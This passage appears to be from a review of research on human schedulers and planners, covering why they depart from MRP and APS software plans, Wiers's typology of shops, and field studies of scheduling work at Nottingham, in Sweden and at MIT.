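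The delay makes it hard for schedulers to learn from results. In a related quantitative study, den Boer concluded that people who plan materials with MRP lacked feedback when setting safety stock (extra parts held in reserve) and safety time (how long parts should arrive before they are needed). But Wiers and McKay cite experimental work in which feedback about results alone impaired learning in complex tasks. When people cannot tell which action led to which result, a score may lead them to worry about their ability instead of improving.

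The analyst has the same difficulty. The combined red run will look like a success if the analyst compares each week's actions with the same week's output, but like a failure if the analyst allows for a week's delay. Trying every combination is also risky, because five kinds of action, five measures of performance and three possible delays give 75 relationships to test. Even if none were real, about four would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

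Wiers had doubts about the method, and concluded in his discussion of the truck case that it is very difficult to construct a reliable quantitative model of production scheduling. Another reason for doubt is that production records do not show the trouble a scheduler has avoided, as with Ralph's early starts. In a model built on recorded breakdowns, a precaution taken on a foreman's warning looks like a schedule change made for no reason.

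The three results therefore deserve different amounts of confidence. The finding that schedulers behaved differently is close to a direct observation. The finding that certain actions helped at first and hurt later depends on the model's account of cause and effect, which is the part Wiers distrusted. None of the results is about whether schedulers accepted a program's plan, but they imply that a week's figures and the quality of the plan on paper are not enough to judge a scheduler who rejects it.

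### Dividing the work between people and software

Wiers's doctoral thesis, *Human-computer interaction in production scheduling* (1997), deals with the design of software for schedulers and contains five field studies. Wiers and McKay report that the studies shared a finding that a computer system could have taken over the routine tasks, while the human scheduler had to handle the exceptional situations. Wiers's finding agrees with what McKay had found. However, the claim about routine tasks is a judgement about what was possible. To confirm it, somebody would have to hand the routine work over to a system and see whether the scheduler took it back.

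Wiers and van der Schaaf made the division more specific. They split scheduling into sub-tasks and argued that the best way to divide them between person and program depends on the type of production unit. They described the human side with existing models from cognitive psychology and illustrated the framework with four case studies.

Wiers and McKay's later chapter uses one such model, by the psychologist James Reason, which has three levels of reasoning. At the skill-based level, people act almost automatically. If something unexpected happens, they look for a familiar pattern and apply an if-then rule, such as "if the machine has just come back from repair, run an unimportant job first". If no rule fits, they have to work out what is going on and devise a solution, which Reason calls knowledge-based reasoning. A solution that works can become a new rule.

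The chapter pairs each level with a type of information. Skill-based work uses well-defined data of the kind already in the system, rule-based work needs some additional data, and knowledge-based work relies on information that nobody has formalised. Software can therefore do most of the skill-based work and some of the rule-based work.

The pairing is useful, but it equates what is routine for a person with what is well defined for a computer, and these can differ. A scheduler may see at a glance that a crew is in no mood for a difficult changeover, yet there is no data for that judgement. Conversely, finding the best order for 200 jobs with different set-up times would defeat most people, though every fact in the problem may be in the database. Wiers and McKay recognise this second case, saying that software has its greatest advantage over people where the process is stable and well understood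 but the number of possible schedules is large.

In one case study, Wiers tried to settle the division of work before anyone designed the software. His *Decision support systems for production scheduling tasks* (1997) sets out a five-step method: analyse the production process, analyse the scheduler's task, redesign the task, design the software to support it, and put the software into use. He applied the first three steps at a large bulk terminal, which handles loose cargo such as coal or ore. Its operations largely resembled those of semi-process industries, which combine continuous flow, as in a refinery, with separate batches or orders.

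The order of the steps matters because redesigning the task first can change how much help the scheduler needs from software. For example, a scheduler at a terminal might spend each morning phoning to find out when ships will arrive. If someone else collected the arrival times, the scheduler might be able to assign ships to berths without much help. A designer who began with the software might instead build a program to assign the berths and leave the phoning as it was. This part of the case study ends with the redesigned task, so it is evidence about how to prepare for scheduling software, not about whether people follow its plans.

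### Four types of shop

The thesis also sorts factories into four types by uncertainty and human recovery, which is meant to help a firm decide how much freedom to give the shop floor. Uncertainty is how often the facts behind the schedule turn out to be wrong or incomplete. Human recovery is the ability of operators to use whatever flexibility they have to prevent or absorb a disturbance. In the table, the circuit board factory is McKay's and the other examples are illustrations.

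| Type | Uncertainty | Human recovery | Example | Wiers and McKay's view of automatic scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth shop | Low | No | A bottling plant with one fast line | Best prospect |
| Stress shop | High | No | An automated paint line with nozzles that clog | Possibly second best |
| Social shop | Low | Yes | An upholstery workshop with a fixed weekly list of sofas | Possibly third best |
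| Sociotechnical shop | High | Yes | McKay's printed circuit board factory | Worst prospect |

Surprises are rare at the bottling plant, and its operators could do little about one except wait for a mechanic. The software can work out an exact sequence, and the scheduler mostly adjusts the program's settings. On the paint line, surprises are common but the operators still cannot reroute anything, so each blockage requires a new schedule from above. Wiers and McKay think software can often supply it, because the right response follows from fixed rules, such as sending only dark colours through until someone cleans the nozzle.

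In the upholstery workshop, six people can each make any of the sofas on the list. If one runs out of a fabric, two of them swap jobs and the group still finishes the list by Friday. Wiers and McKay suggest that the scheduler of a social shop like this one should recommend a sequence and timing, and set limits on how far operators may move each job forward or back. Operators can often deal with a disturbance faster than the scheduler because they are close to the work.

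Those limits are hard to set, because limits that are correct for each job separately can together permit a schedule that misses a deadline. Suppose one machine has two jobs, both ready at 9:00 and each taking 2 hours. Job R must finish by 12:00, so its latest start is 10:00. Job P must finish by 16:00, so its latest start is 14:00. An operator who starts P at 9:00 is within P's limit, but R can't start until 11:00 and will finish an hour late. To give operators this freedom safely, the software must recalculate the limits after every choice, or the scheduler must make them much tighter.

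The circuit board factory has frequent surprises and people who can respond to them. Nobody can build all the necessary flexibility into a program beforehand, because some problems will be new. Wiers and McKay recommend software that helps identify patterns, predict trouble and suggest solutions. In 2006, they knew of no commercial system that did this for such factories.

A factory's type isn't always clear. Wiers and McKay say that the uncertainty dimension mainly concerns information and that the recovery dimension concerns uncertainty in carrying out the plan. But their stress shop, which is on the uncertain side, has reliable information and trouble only in execution. A factory with good data and bad machines could therefore go under either heading. Human recovery is also partly a choice. If the owner of the paint line trains the operators to spray by hand and lets them decide when,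 the stress shop becomes a sociotechnical one, even though the nozzles are still unreliable.

### Does the typology predict whether shops follow the plan?

At the two extremes, the type of shop seems to match how much schedulers change the software's plan. The automated work cells and process plants that follow the plan are smooth shops, and the factories McKay studied, where schedulers changed a great deal of it, are sociotechnical ones.

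This is weaker support than it looks, since low uncertainty is part of the definition of a smooth shop. If a researcher calls a factory smooth because its plans work, their success cannot also confirm the typology. The sociotechnical cases are not independent evidence either, because McKay's studies came first and Wiers knew of them. A proper test would classify factories by something other than their schedules, such as breakdown records and the number of machines each operator can run, and then measure how much of each plan was carried out.

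The typology could be wrong about the middle types. Wiers and McKay rank both types without human recovery as better suited to automatic scheduling than both types with it, which makes the operators' ability to intervene a bigger obstacle than uncertainty. They also say that a stress shop cannot carry out its schedule as planned, so the ranking must reflect how much of the scheduling a program could do, not how long each plan lasts. For example, a program for the paint line might issue ten schedules a day, with the line following each one exactly until the next blockage.

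Wiers's work on transparency, which is how far users can see what the software is doing and why, casts doubt on even that. He argued that schedulers who often have to reschedule want direct control and find that an opaque system gets in their way. The scheduler of a stress shop reschedules constantly, because the operators cannot absorb any of the disruption. If he is right, schedulers in a stress shop are likely to override an opaque program, however good its rules are. Wiers and McKay's chapter includes no case of a stress shop that could test this.

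Two other observations do not fit the typology neatly. Wiers and McKay give no shop type for the factory whose schedulers deleted the software's plan every morning, so we cannot tell whether it supports the typology. They also describe a job shop with many ill-defined problems, where people modified about 30% of the daily reports from a custom-built system, some only slightly. These were reports rather than schedules, but the figure suggests that much of a program's output can go unchanged even in an unpromising factory if the program suits its users.

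### Disagreement over autonomy

Wiers later studied whether the people involved agree about who may change what, a factor the typology leaves out. Installing an APS system often moves decisions from operators into the system. In *The relationship between shop floor autonomy and APS implementation success*, Wiers (2009) compared two cases at opposite extremes of autonomy. He found that more than one division of autonomy can work in the same situation, and that disagreement between the scheduler and the shop floor about this division is a key factor in why an implementation may fail.

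In a workshop where the operators have always chosen the order of the day's jobs, a new APS system might give every job a start time. With the same machines and the same uncertainty, the result depends on how people understand these times. If everyone takes them as a guide, the operators can go on choosing the order and the system can still warn of late orders. Taking them as instructions can also work, provided everyone does so and the data are good. But if the scheduler means them as instructions and the operators take them as a guide, the scheduler's screen will soon show jobs in the wrong places, and the next schedule will be based on those errors.

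The disagreement in Wiers's comparison is between the scheduler and the shop floor, not between the scheduler and the program. This differs from most of the departures McKay recorded, but the way APS systems work makes the two easy to confuse. *Designing, Selecting, Implementing and Using APS Systems* (Wiers and de Kok, 2018) defines such a system by three parts: a model of the factory, an engine that immediately recalculates the consequences of any change, and an interactive chart. It describes the idea that an APS system is basically an algorithm that generates a schedule as a widespread misconception. Algorithms are optional, and their use on real problems is limited. In many factories, the schedule in the system may therefore be largely the scheduler's own work. Operators who ignore such a schedule are rejecting a colleague's decisions, and better algorithms would not change their minds.

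By 2018 Wiers had both studied APS projects and worked on them at the software company Quintiq. He and de Kok count an implementation as successful only if people use the system and it improves the company's operations. They say that success stories are easy to find, but also that some companies eventually stopped using their systems and others never got them to work. The type of shop is only one of the conditions they consider. They discuss whether an organisation is ready for APS under four headings, which are vision, brains, data and predictability, and they devote a separate section to agreement on who decides what.

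*Shop floor characteristics influencing the use of advanced planning and scheduling systems* (2012) takes a similar view of the causes. It compares three companies that all used an APS scheduling module, and treats the manufacturing process, the type of shop and the quality of the data as separate influences on how they used it. Separating them makes sense, because bad records and a chaotic factory can each make schedules useless on their own. But with only three companies, it is hard to tell how much each of the three influences matters.

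Wiers's explanation has a similar problem, because it rests on two cases and the system's failure could have caused the disagreement instead of resulting from it. Operators who receive poor schedules have good reason to demand more freedom. To tell which came first, a researcher would have to ask the scheduler and the operators before the system arrived which decisions each expected to make once it was in use.

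## Planners who ignored a system with an adequate model

Planners often have good reason to ignore MRP. In *Improving production planning through finite-capacity MRP*, Rossi, Pozzi and colleagues attribute infeasible schedules to MRP's fixed lead times and its disregard of capacity limits. The results include fluctuating workloads and a lot of adjustment. The model's faults are enough to explain why planners in such a factory set the software's advice aside.

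Many researchers had argued that planning systems were inadequate, but it was unclear how much planners disregarded the systems' proposals. In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008), Jan Fransoo and Wiers, both of Eindhoven, studied a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately, so an inadequate model could not explain why planners ignored its advice. They compared the planners' decisions with the system's proposals. The planners systematically neglected a large part of the advice, and they neglected more of it when the planning problem was more complex.

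McKay's fieldwork showed that missing context is a common reason people override software. These planners had a system with an adequate model and still did not accept most of its advice, which suggests that missing context is not the only reason.

However, an adequate model can still lack information. The program in the three-job example could have had a rule for repaired machines and still chosen the wrong order if nobody had entered the repair. Azani and colleagues take Fransoo and Wiers to be arguing something similar, that planners make large adjustments, particularly in complex tasks, mainly because planning systems lack necessary information. The two accounts are compatible if the model had the right structure but lacked some of that week's information. In that case the study is evidence against blaming the model, but missing information could still be the reason planners ignored the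 system.

The finding about complexity seems surprising if complexity means having many items, resources and relations, because a computer's advantage over a person should be greatest when there is a lot to calculate. But Azani and colleagues distinguish this from complexity that comes from uncertainty, such as late suppliers and machine breakdowns, where ignoring the computer seems fairly sensible.

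How often planners ignore a system also depends on what counts as following its advice. Suppose a system proposes orders of 60 pumps for weeks 3, 6 and 9, and the planner orders 60 for weeks 4, 7 and 10. The planner has kept the proposed quantities but moved every order a week later. A supplier who has to deliver in a particular week would count three disagreements, though a manager who cares about the total for the quarter would count none.

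### How MRP advice becomes unstable

Some of the software's advice is not worth following even when its model is right. Suppose a factory has 60 pumps in stock and expects to sell 20 a week. The stock will last until the end of week 3, so the next order must arrive in week 4. If customers take 21 pumps in week 1, the factory expects to have only 19 left for week 3, so one extra sale means the whole order must arrive a week earlier.

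If customers then take 19 pumps in week 2, the order moves back again.

| When MRP runs | Pumps in stock | Expected stock at the end of week 3 | Order must arrive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of week 1 | 60 | 0 | Week 4 |
| After week 1 (21 sold) | 39 | −1 | Week 3 |
| After week 2 (19 sold) | 20 | 0 | Week 4 |

A planner who followed the second run might have arranged overtime and asked the foundry to hurry its castings, then learned a week later that neither was necessary. A planner who ignored the run would have avoided that work, but researchers comparing the system's advice with planners' decisions would have recorded a neglected recommendation.

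Safety stock does not stop MRP from moving the order. Suppose the factory starts with 70 pumps and has a target reserve of 10. After one extra sale, MRP projects 9 pumps at the end of week 3 and brings the order forward as before. But the planner can see that a reserve of 9 is nearly as good as 10, and has even less reason to act.

Planning researchers call this instability nervousness. Inderfurth reviews the mathematical work on it in *Liber Amicorum Ton de Kok*, a book honouring Wiers's co-author on APS systems. The models cover a single product with random demand that has a constant average, and they compare the orders planned in one period with those planned in the next. In these models, the reorder point, the stock level that triggers a new order, has no effect on nervousness. Raising it increases the stock but leaves the pattern of orders unchanged, as in the example with the reserve.

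Lot size affects how stable plans are. Inderfurth describes a stability scale on which 100% means that successive plans always agree on whether to place an order in the coming period, and 0% means that they disagree as much as possible. If the factory orders in multiples of a fixed lot, stability is lowest when the lot is between one and two periods' demand. It is then 87% when demand varies little and 57% when it varies a great deal. Under another common rule, which tops the stock up to a set level whenever it falls below the reorder point, the lowest values are 61% and 45%. Very small and very large lots both bring stability close to 100%.

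If there is always some demand, ordering at fixed intervals prevents changes in timing, although the quantities still change. These percentages are not estimates of how often a real factory's plans will change, because a real factory has many products and several levels of parts. They do show that a system with a correct model and correct arithmetic can give advice that keeps changing.

According to O'Reilly's *MRP Management*, part of an operations management textbook, many firms do not want to respond to minor changes in dates or quantities, and their staff judge whether a change is needed before passing it to other departments. Some planners who seem to ignore the system's advice may therefore be screening it as part of their job.

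Planners and suppliers can also make the instability worse. Azani and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Haeussler and colleagues on suppliers who keep updating their lead times to protect themselves from penalties. Each update prompts more intervention, which leads to overproduction and excess stock. In *Improving Plan Stability in Semiconductor Manufacturing Through Stochastic Optimization*, Weijers, Sluijter and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make the plans themselves steadier at the chip maker NXP.

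### Why planners might ignore good advice

Planners may receive too much advice. MRP creates orders to meet demand, but where a planner has already fixed an order, it issues an exception message advising the planner what to do, according to a 2020 post on SAP Community, a site run by the software company SAP. Factory Physics, a consultancy, repeats a conference speaker's story about a very large company that had about 25,000 of these messages a week. The company paid contractors to work through the whole list, and on Monday the planners came back to a new one. At one minute per message, a week's list would take one person about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. The story is second-hand and comes from a firm that sells advice on planning, but even a far shorter list would be too long for one planner.

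Planners also have other things to do. Larco Martinelli, Wiers and Fransoo (2013), in *Scheduling the scheduling task*, followed seven schedulers at a large chemical company through entire eight-hour shifts, and describe time as a scheduler's most critical resource. They also asked 21 schedulers there to choose from a list of six priorities. The top three were avoiding lost sales, minimising delays, and responding quickly to requests from the plants and sales staff. A scheduler with these priorities may well answer a salesman's call before opening the message list. The scheduler's goal may also differ from the one the software is set up to meet. If the software is meant to keep stock low, a scheduler who is afraid of losing a sale can reach a different decision from the same facts.

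Another possibility is that planners lose trust in a system after seeing it make mistakes. Wiers and McKay describe two experiments by Muir and Moray in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. The participants' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was, and any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even if it had no effect on overall performance. A planner who sees an order move from week 4 to week 3 and back may take this for incompetence, although every calculation was correct.

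Azani and colleagues cite several forecasting experiments with similar results, in which people often rejected an algorithm's predictions even when these were accurate enough, and did so more after receiving bad advice. They also cite Himmelstein and Budescu, who found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice does not always predict which advice they use. Asking planners whether they trust the system would therefore not reliably show whether they use its advice.

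Planners may also ignore a system because they are confident that they can do better. Kleinmuntz (1990), as summarised by Wiers and McKay, asked why people rely on their own judgement when a decision technique would help them. He suggested that they reject techniques they know to be imperfect and believe, perhaps wrongly, that more mental effort brings better results. He thought this especially likely when people are confident of their expertise. An experienced planner could therefore expect to improve on a particular schedule even while knowing that the software is right more often than not.

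On a busy day, overloaded planners would be expected to leave more of the software's advice unread. But in a study by Jung and Seiter, cited by Azani and colleagues, people under time pressure were more willing to take an algorithm's suggestions because they had less confidence in their own choices. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether accepting a suggestion takes any work. In a forecasting program, it may only mean leaving a number alone, whereas acting on an MRP message to bring an order forward can take three phone calls.

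### Den Boer's material planners

Den Boer's field study of MRP planners, published in 1992 and 1994, used a model with the same three groups of variables as Wiers's truck study, plus the environment. According to Wiers and McKay, it followed paramorphic representation, an approach from psychology in which a researcher looks for a formula that reproduces a person's judgements from the available information, without assuming that the person thinks that way. For example, a formula might predict a planner's safety stock from past shortages and late deliveries, even if the planner has never done such a calculation.

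Den Boer concluded that planners lacked feedback when setting safety stock and safety time, which helps explain how bad habits can last. Suppose a planner raises the safety stock of a pump from 30 to 50, and the stock never falls below 28 all year. With the same pattern of orders, a safety stock of 30 would have left at least 8 pumps on the shelf, so the extra 20 were never needed. But the planner sees a year without shortages, and the decision looks like a success unless someone does the calculation.

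In an experiment with a production planning task, Davis and Kotteman found that people used a decision rule more when feedback showed them how their own results compared with what the rule would have achieved. Describing how the rule affected performance also helped, though somewhat less. Wiers and McKay warn that this is hard to copy in a factory because scheduling performance is difficult to measure, and monitoring it is of limited value when conditions are unstable. A lack of feedback can also explain only why a planner keeps ignoring good advice, not why the planner started ignoring it.

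Azani and colleagues report a related proposal from Fransoo and Wiers that planners change the system's parameters instead of its final plans, provided they have the feedback to do so. For example, a planner who adds five castings to every order because some always arrive cracked could instead enter a scrap allowance once. Den Boer's finding shows that this would be difficult, because planners already had too little feedback on the settings they would need to get right.

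### More complex problems, more kinds of action

Complexity might make planners fall back on habit. Research on cognitive load (the demands a task makes on the mind) suggests that people resort to routine and vary their actions less as complexity and workload increase. But control theory suggests that more complex problems require more varied responses. For example, a building that needs only a heater on a cold day also needs cooling if the afternoon turns hot.

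Fransoo and Wiers's *Action variety of planners* (2005), a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, tested these predictions at a chemical plant. The plant had a single work centre, which kept the problem simple enough to measure the main effect. The planning data came from the plant's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software in which a firm records its orders, stock and production. Without time pressure, greater complexity led planners to use a wider variety of actions, as control theory would suggest.

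This result makes it less likely that planners depart from advice on complex problems simply because they have fallen back on a few habits. But it applies where there is no time pressure, so it is weak evidence about a planner with thousands of unread messages. The variety of a planner's actions also doesn't show how often they ignore the advice or how good their plans are. A planner who rounds every order up to a full lorry constantly departs from the advice with a single kind of action, and one who tries ten kinds may be no nearer a good plan.

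### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the explanations predict that planners will ignore more advice when the problem is more complex, so this finding cannot show which of them is right.

| Explanation | Why neglect might rise with complexity | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too many messages | Complex problems produce more messages | Planners ignore more advice on days with long lists, even when the problem is no harder |
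| Distrust after visible errors | Complex problems give the system more chances to err | Neglect rises just after an error |
| Confidence in one's own expertise | Extra thought seems more worthwhile, though hard problems may also shake confidence | Confident planners override more than doubtful ones who receive the same advice |
| Lack of feedback | It is harder to trace a result to a decision | Neglect falls when planners see what the advice would have achieved |
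| Information the researchers did not see | More outside facts affect the decision | Overrides follow news that is not in the system |

Comparing proposals with decisions can show that planners depart from the advice, and if the model is adequate, poor modelling is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison alone cannot distinguish between the five explanations in the table. Dated records would help test the first two, because an analyst could count each day's messages and check what happened after an error. They would also show how often a later MRP run withdrew advice that a planner had ignored. Testing the effect of confidence would require several planners with similar work, and testing feedback would require an experiment. To discover information that nobody entered in the system, a researcher would probably have to sit in the planning office and listen to the phone calls, as McKay did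 with schedulers.

Making planners type in a reason for every override would change the behaviour under study. Azani and colleagues describe an experiment in which forecasters accepted more of a computer's suggestions when Goodwin asked them to give a reason for each change they made to its forecasts.

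## The Nottingham studies of schedulers in several industries

McKay spent months with individual schedulers and showed in detail how they worked, but not whether schedulers in other industries did the same kind of work. MacCarthy, John Wilson and their colleagues at the University of Nottingham in England set out to compare schedulers across firms. Their main result, reported in *A New Model of Scheduling in Manufacturing* (Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy, 2004), was that schedulers spent little time making schedules. In most cases an information system had already produced the schedule, and the scheduler's work was to get the factory to carry it out.

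The sample was small. Larco Martinelli and colleagues put it at seven schedulers in four companies.

### How the group studied schedulers

Crawford and colleagues (1999) described the practical difficulties of this kind of fieldwork, including working out whom to study. Many firms have no full-time scheduler. MacCarthy reports that Halsall and colleagues surveyed smaller British manufacturers and found that over 60% had staff whose main responsibility was scheduling. In the rest, somebody presumably did it alongside another job.

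The schedulers in the Nottingham sample worked in different industries and conditions. Some worked alone and others in a team. Some had the latest software, while others were coping with old systems that the firm had never replaced. To give such varied cases a common basis, MacCarthy, Wilson and Crawford (2001), in *Human performance in industrial scheduling*, drew up a framework with a standard set of research questions about the factory's environment, the planning and scheduling process, and performance.

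The researchers watched the schedulers at work and interviewed them and other key staff. They also used retrospective decision probing, going back over a decision with the person who made it. For example, an observer might see a scheduler take a phone call and then move a job to another machine, but would have to ask to learn that the caller was a foreman who never called about minor problems. Asking later avoids interrupting the work, although people can give tidier reasons than they had at the time.

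This interest in real decisions came partly from naturalistic decision making, a branch of psychology that studies how people decide when information is limited and conditions keep changing. Its researchers explain decisions partly by experience, since an experienced person may recognise a situation and its possible remedies without comparing every option.

Finally, the group asked the schedulers to check its findings. This is useful for catching misunderstandings about what happened, but it is a poor way to judge whether the schedulers made good decisions. *Human Aspects of Scheduling* (Boasson, 2007), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cites work by Liu, Fuld and colleagues in which people monitoring their own performance were reluctant to call it less than optimal and not very sensitive to when it was.

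Crawford and colleagues preferred fieldwork because they thought laboratory experiments left out too much of a scheduler's world. An experimenter who varies the number of machines may conclude that this number is what matters, when the important things in a factory are motivation, disturbances and personal relationships. Boasson finds the argument flawed because, if uncertainty and constant change influence schedulers so strongly, an experimenter should be able to introduce them in a laboratory and measure their effects. This reply is fair about uncertainty but less convincing about relationships, because a volunteer who meets a "foreman" for an afternoon has no history of favours with that person and no reason to protect the relationship.

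### Little time spent making schedules

Jackson and colleagues wrote that schedulers supported "the transfer of a virtual production plan into production reality". The schedulers did this by making sure that materials, people and machines were in place when a job was due to start, and by dealing with whatever threatened to stop it.

The finding partly depends on the factories. A scheduler will spend little time generating the schedule if a system does it, and the proportion could be higher in a firm without such a system. The time spent on a task also doesn't show how important it is. A scheduler may take five minutes to decide which of two customers will get a late order and the rest of the morning to tell people about it, but the decision determines what the factory does.

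Jackson and colleagues' account was also qualitative, and Larco Martinelli and colleagues point out that detailed observations are very hard to collect in a uniform format from seven people at four companies. Their own study at a chemical company avoided this problem because the schedulers there looked after different plants but used the same procedures and software. Over 19 shifts, observers recorded when each task started and finished, what had prompted it, and whether the scheduler completed it.

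They used the Nottingham categories and found that the schedulers spent more time receiving and passing on information than making scheduling decisions. Most tasks began with someone else's request, but the schedulers could usually choose what to do next because an email can wait, unlike a phone call or a person at the desk. They also often broke off one task to start another without being interrupted.

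This supports the Nottingham result with measurements, at least for one company. But the boundary between the two kinds of work is uncertain. A scheduler who spends 20 minutes finding out whether a tanker will be late, and one minute deciding to leave the schedule alone, has arguably spent all 21 minutes on a decision. Much of the time spent on information also went to other people's requests, which Larco Martinelli and colleagues take as a sign that the firm's information systems were not giving those people enough support. Better systems might therefore change how schedulers spend their day, so the pattern may not be inherent in the job.

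Schedulers may also have good reason to put other people's questions first. A sales representative with a customer on the phone may find a rough delivery date now more useful than a slightly better schedule later. In a survey by de Snoo and colleagues, cited by Larco Martinelli and colleagues, 45% of respondents thought responding quickly was more important than optimising planning and scheduling decisions. The figure was 55% where uncertainty was high.

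### Tasks, roles and monitoring

Jackson and colleagues separate schedulers' activities, which they call tasks, from schedulers' position among other people. They sort the tasks into three kinds. The examples come from MacCarthy.

- Formal tasks are those the organisation explicitly gives the scheduler, such as keeping a plant supplied with work or reporting regularly on its status.
- Maintenance tasks are necessary for doing the job properly, whether or not anybody has written them down. Sorting information is one, and checking data from different sources is another.
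- Compensation tasks make up for a weakness elsewhere. If somebody forgets to order a material on time, the scheduler has to deal with the shortage.

One activity can belong to more than one kind. Checking whether the materials for next week's jobs will be available is ordinary maintenance, but if it takes all morning because the stock records are unreliable, much of that morning is compensation. The distinction is useful to managers because compensation is the part the firm can reduce, by correcting the records or changing the ordering procedure. Managers may not notice that these changes are needed if the scheduler is very good at compensating.

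Roles are the wider expectations and responsibilities that come with the job. In the interpersonal role, schedulers build a network of contacts over the years and use it to negotiate and ask for favours. They often mediate between planners who want an urgent order pushed through and shop-floor staff who want a steady run of work. A scheduler might persuade a supervisor to interrupt a long run for the urgent order by promising not to interrupt the line again that week.

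The Nottingham researchers describe the scheduler's informational role as that of a hub and filter. As a hub, the scheduler is the person everyone goes to, both to get information and to give it. As a filter, the scheduler checks, interprets and updates the information before passing it on. If an operator reports that a machine is "playing up", the scheduler has to find out whether this means losing ten minutes or a day, and then decide whether the sales office needs to know. Higher-level planning typically can't handle this much detail so close to production.

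The decisional role includes predicting problems as well as solving them. In MacCarthy's example, a scheduler hears that a material may run short. The scheduler can try to disturb the schedule as little as possible, prepare a way to return to it within a limited time, or take advantage of the situation, for instance by using an expected gap on a machine for a repair the factory has been putting off.

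Monitoring supports all of this. Schedulers watch "hard" data, such as stock levels and machine utilisation, and "soft" data, such as jobs that will soon be added to the schedule. They also watch for exceptional events, such as the sudden failure of a process. Monitoring may be a routine glance at a screen or close attention to one troublesome job.

Larco Martinelli, Fransoo and colleagues (2020), in *The scheduler's balancing act of sensing and reacting*, again followed schedulers at a large company and found that they prioritized checking email over watching the software for disruptions. Schedulers with this habit may learn about problems that only the software has recorded more slowly than those somebody has complained about.

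The model does not put these activities in order, unlike the seven-step morning routine that McKay and Buzacott described. The two are compatible if a scheduler starts with a routine and then spends much of the day responding to other people. The Nottingham categories are so broad that they also fit a head waiter, who has formal duties, makes up for other people's mistakes, relies on contacts, passes on information and watches for trouble, so it is not very surprising that seven different schedulers all fitted the model. The claim about time is more informative, because it could easily have turned out to be false.

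### A lingerie factory before and during MRP

Vernon's study of a lingerie factory is especially useful because it covers the same workplace before and during the introduction of MRP. The production manager was responsible for scheduling. According to MacCarthy's summary, compiling the schedule was only part of the manager's job, and gathering information and sorting out problems took up a significant share of the time.

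With the new system in place, the line supervisors and the manager compiled the schedule together, and the process became more transparent. People still made the schedule, as one would expect, since MRP leaves the order of jobs on the shop floor for them to decide.

Compiling a schedule jointly probably helps because the supervisor can point out problems earlier. Suppose a manager working alone assigns a line 500 bras for Monday, and the supervisor knows that two of the machinists who can sew that style will be away. If the supervisor first sees the schedule on Monday morning, the manager has to solve the problem then. If they draw up the schedule together on the previous Thursday, they can avoid the problem by choosing another style.

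It is hard to say how much of the change the software caused. A firm that introduces MRP has to clean up its data and get people from different departments to talk to each other, and either could have made scheduling more open without a new system. Practices that start during an implementation may also fade once the project team leaves. Vernon's study covered one factory and had no comparison site, so it can show that scheduling became a joint activity when the factory introduced MRP, but not that MRP would have this effect elsewhere.

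Vernon also asked whether all of the manager's activities were necessary, since some added no value. A firm that wants to help its scheduler should first find out whether the problem lies in the organisation or in the software. If a manager walks to the cutting room four times a day because nobody there reports shortages, a new scheduling program would not end those trips, and the simplest remedy may be to have somebody report the shortages.

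Vernon's work belongs with other field studies that appeared around the same time as MacCarthy and Wilson's *Human Performance in Planning and Scheduling* (2001), a book with cases from clothing, steel, machine tools, paper and cars. Webster studied a cutting tool manufacturer where one scheduler managed a complex factory. This case is a useful check on the Nottingham result because the scheduling was largely manual. Much of the emphasis was still on spotting problems early, and the scheduler's personal network was a significant part of the role.

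Harvey studied production supervisors in twelve small and medium-sized companies that made goods to order. Supervisors' duties differed a good deal even between similar firms, much as the truck schedulers in Wiers's study behaved differently in equal units. Across the companies, Harvey found that informal systems were important in making the formal ones work. Some planning was informal because everyone accepted that a matter could not be planned formally or did not need to be. Other informal planning had no official recognition. This kind is riskier for a firm because managers can easily abolish it by accident when they reorganise a department or replace a supervisor.

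### Swedish woodworking firms and a case from MIT

Research in Sweden produced similar findings. Berglund and Karltun (2007), in *Human, technological and organizational aspects influencing the production scheduling process*, studied four companies and concluded that the schedulers' human capabilities influenced the outcome of the scheduling process. Berglund's dissertation, *Using Tentacles in Planning and Scheduling Work*, also covers four companies, a sawmill and makers of parquet floors, furniture and houses. These may well be the same four companies, so the two works should not count as separate confirmation.

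The dissertation drew on 20 days of observation and 65 interviews. About two thirds of the schedulers' activities were what one would expect from their tasks. The other third depended on the individual scheduler and the context. This third differs from the Nottingham group's compensation tasks. For example, a scheduler whom colleagues consult because he is good with spreadsheets has a role that depends on him personally, but he is not necessarily making up for a fault in the system. These figures are also shares of activities, so they are a poor guide to how the schedulers divided their time.

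Berglund's schedulers passed on information and solved problems, like those in the Nottingham sample. The Swedish work describes in more detail how the commercial and manufacturing sides of a firm are linked. When a customer asks whether the factory can make something by a certain date, the sales staff want to say yes and the production staff want to keep to their plan. Planners and schedulers had to find an answer that both sides could accept. They had no official power to give orders and influenced other people mainly through information, expertise and social skills, which makes it harder to say who decides what the factory makes.

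Boasson asked why people depart from the recommendations of expensive scheduling systems. The thesis cites studies in which the average rate of departure was 30% to 40%, and a senior analyst at one large company who put it at around 10%. These sources are too different to give a typical figure.

Boasson first worked out how one might expect a scheduler to build a schedule. Many standard rules in operations research sort jobs by a single attribute, such as due date (earliest first) or processing time (shortest first). Some psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, think people often decide in a similar way, relying on one good reason and ignoring the rest. A scheduler short of time might therefore apply one such rule to a group of jobs, and perhaps switch to another for the next group.

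The case study, at a large manufacturing company, did not support this. Real scheduling differed from what Boasson had expected from both operations research and cognitive psychology. The finding complements the Nottingham result, which came mostly from people who did not build their own schedules. It suggests that sorting jobs by a simple rule poorly describes even the part of the work that looks most like sequencing, though a study of one company cannot establish how common this is.

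### When the schedule stands but the work is still to do

In the earlier cases, schedulers changed the software's plan or set it aside. The Nottingham findings show that a plan can need a good deal of human work even when schedulers leave it unchanged.

Suppose a system schedules 300 chair frames to start on a gluing press at 10:00 on Thursday. The stock record shows three drums of glue, and the job needs two. The glue figure has been wrong before, so on Wednesday the scheduler rings the storeman and learns that there is only one drum. The supplier cannot deliver until Friday. The scheduler persuades the supervisor of the table line to lend a drum, and promises in return to get some table legs through the lathe early next week. A fitter who was going to service the press on Thursday morning agrees to come at lunchtime instead. The press starts on the chair frames at 10:00 on Thursday.

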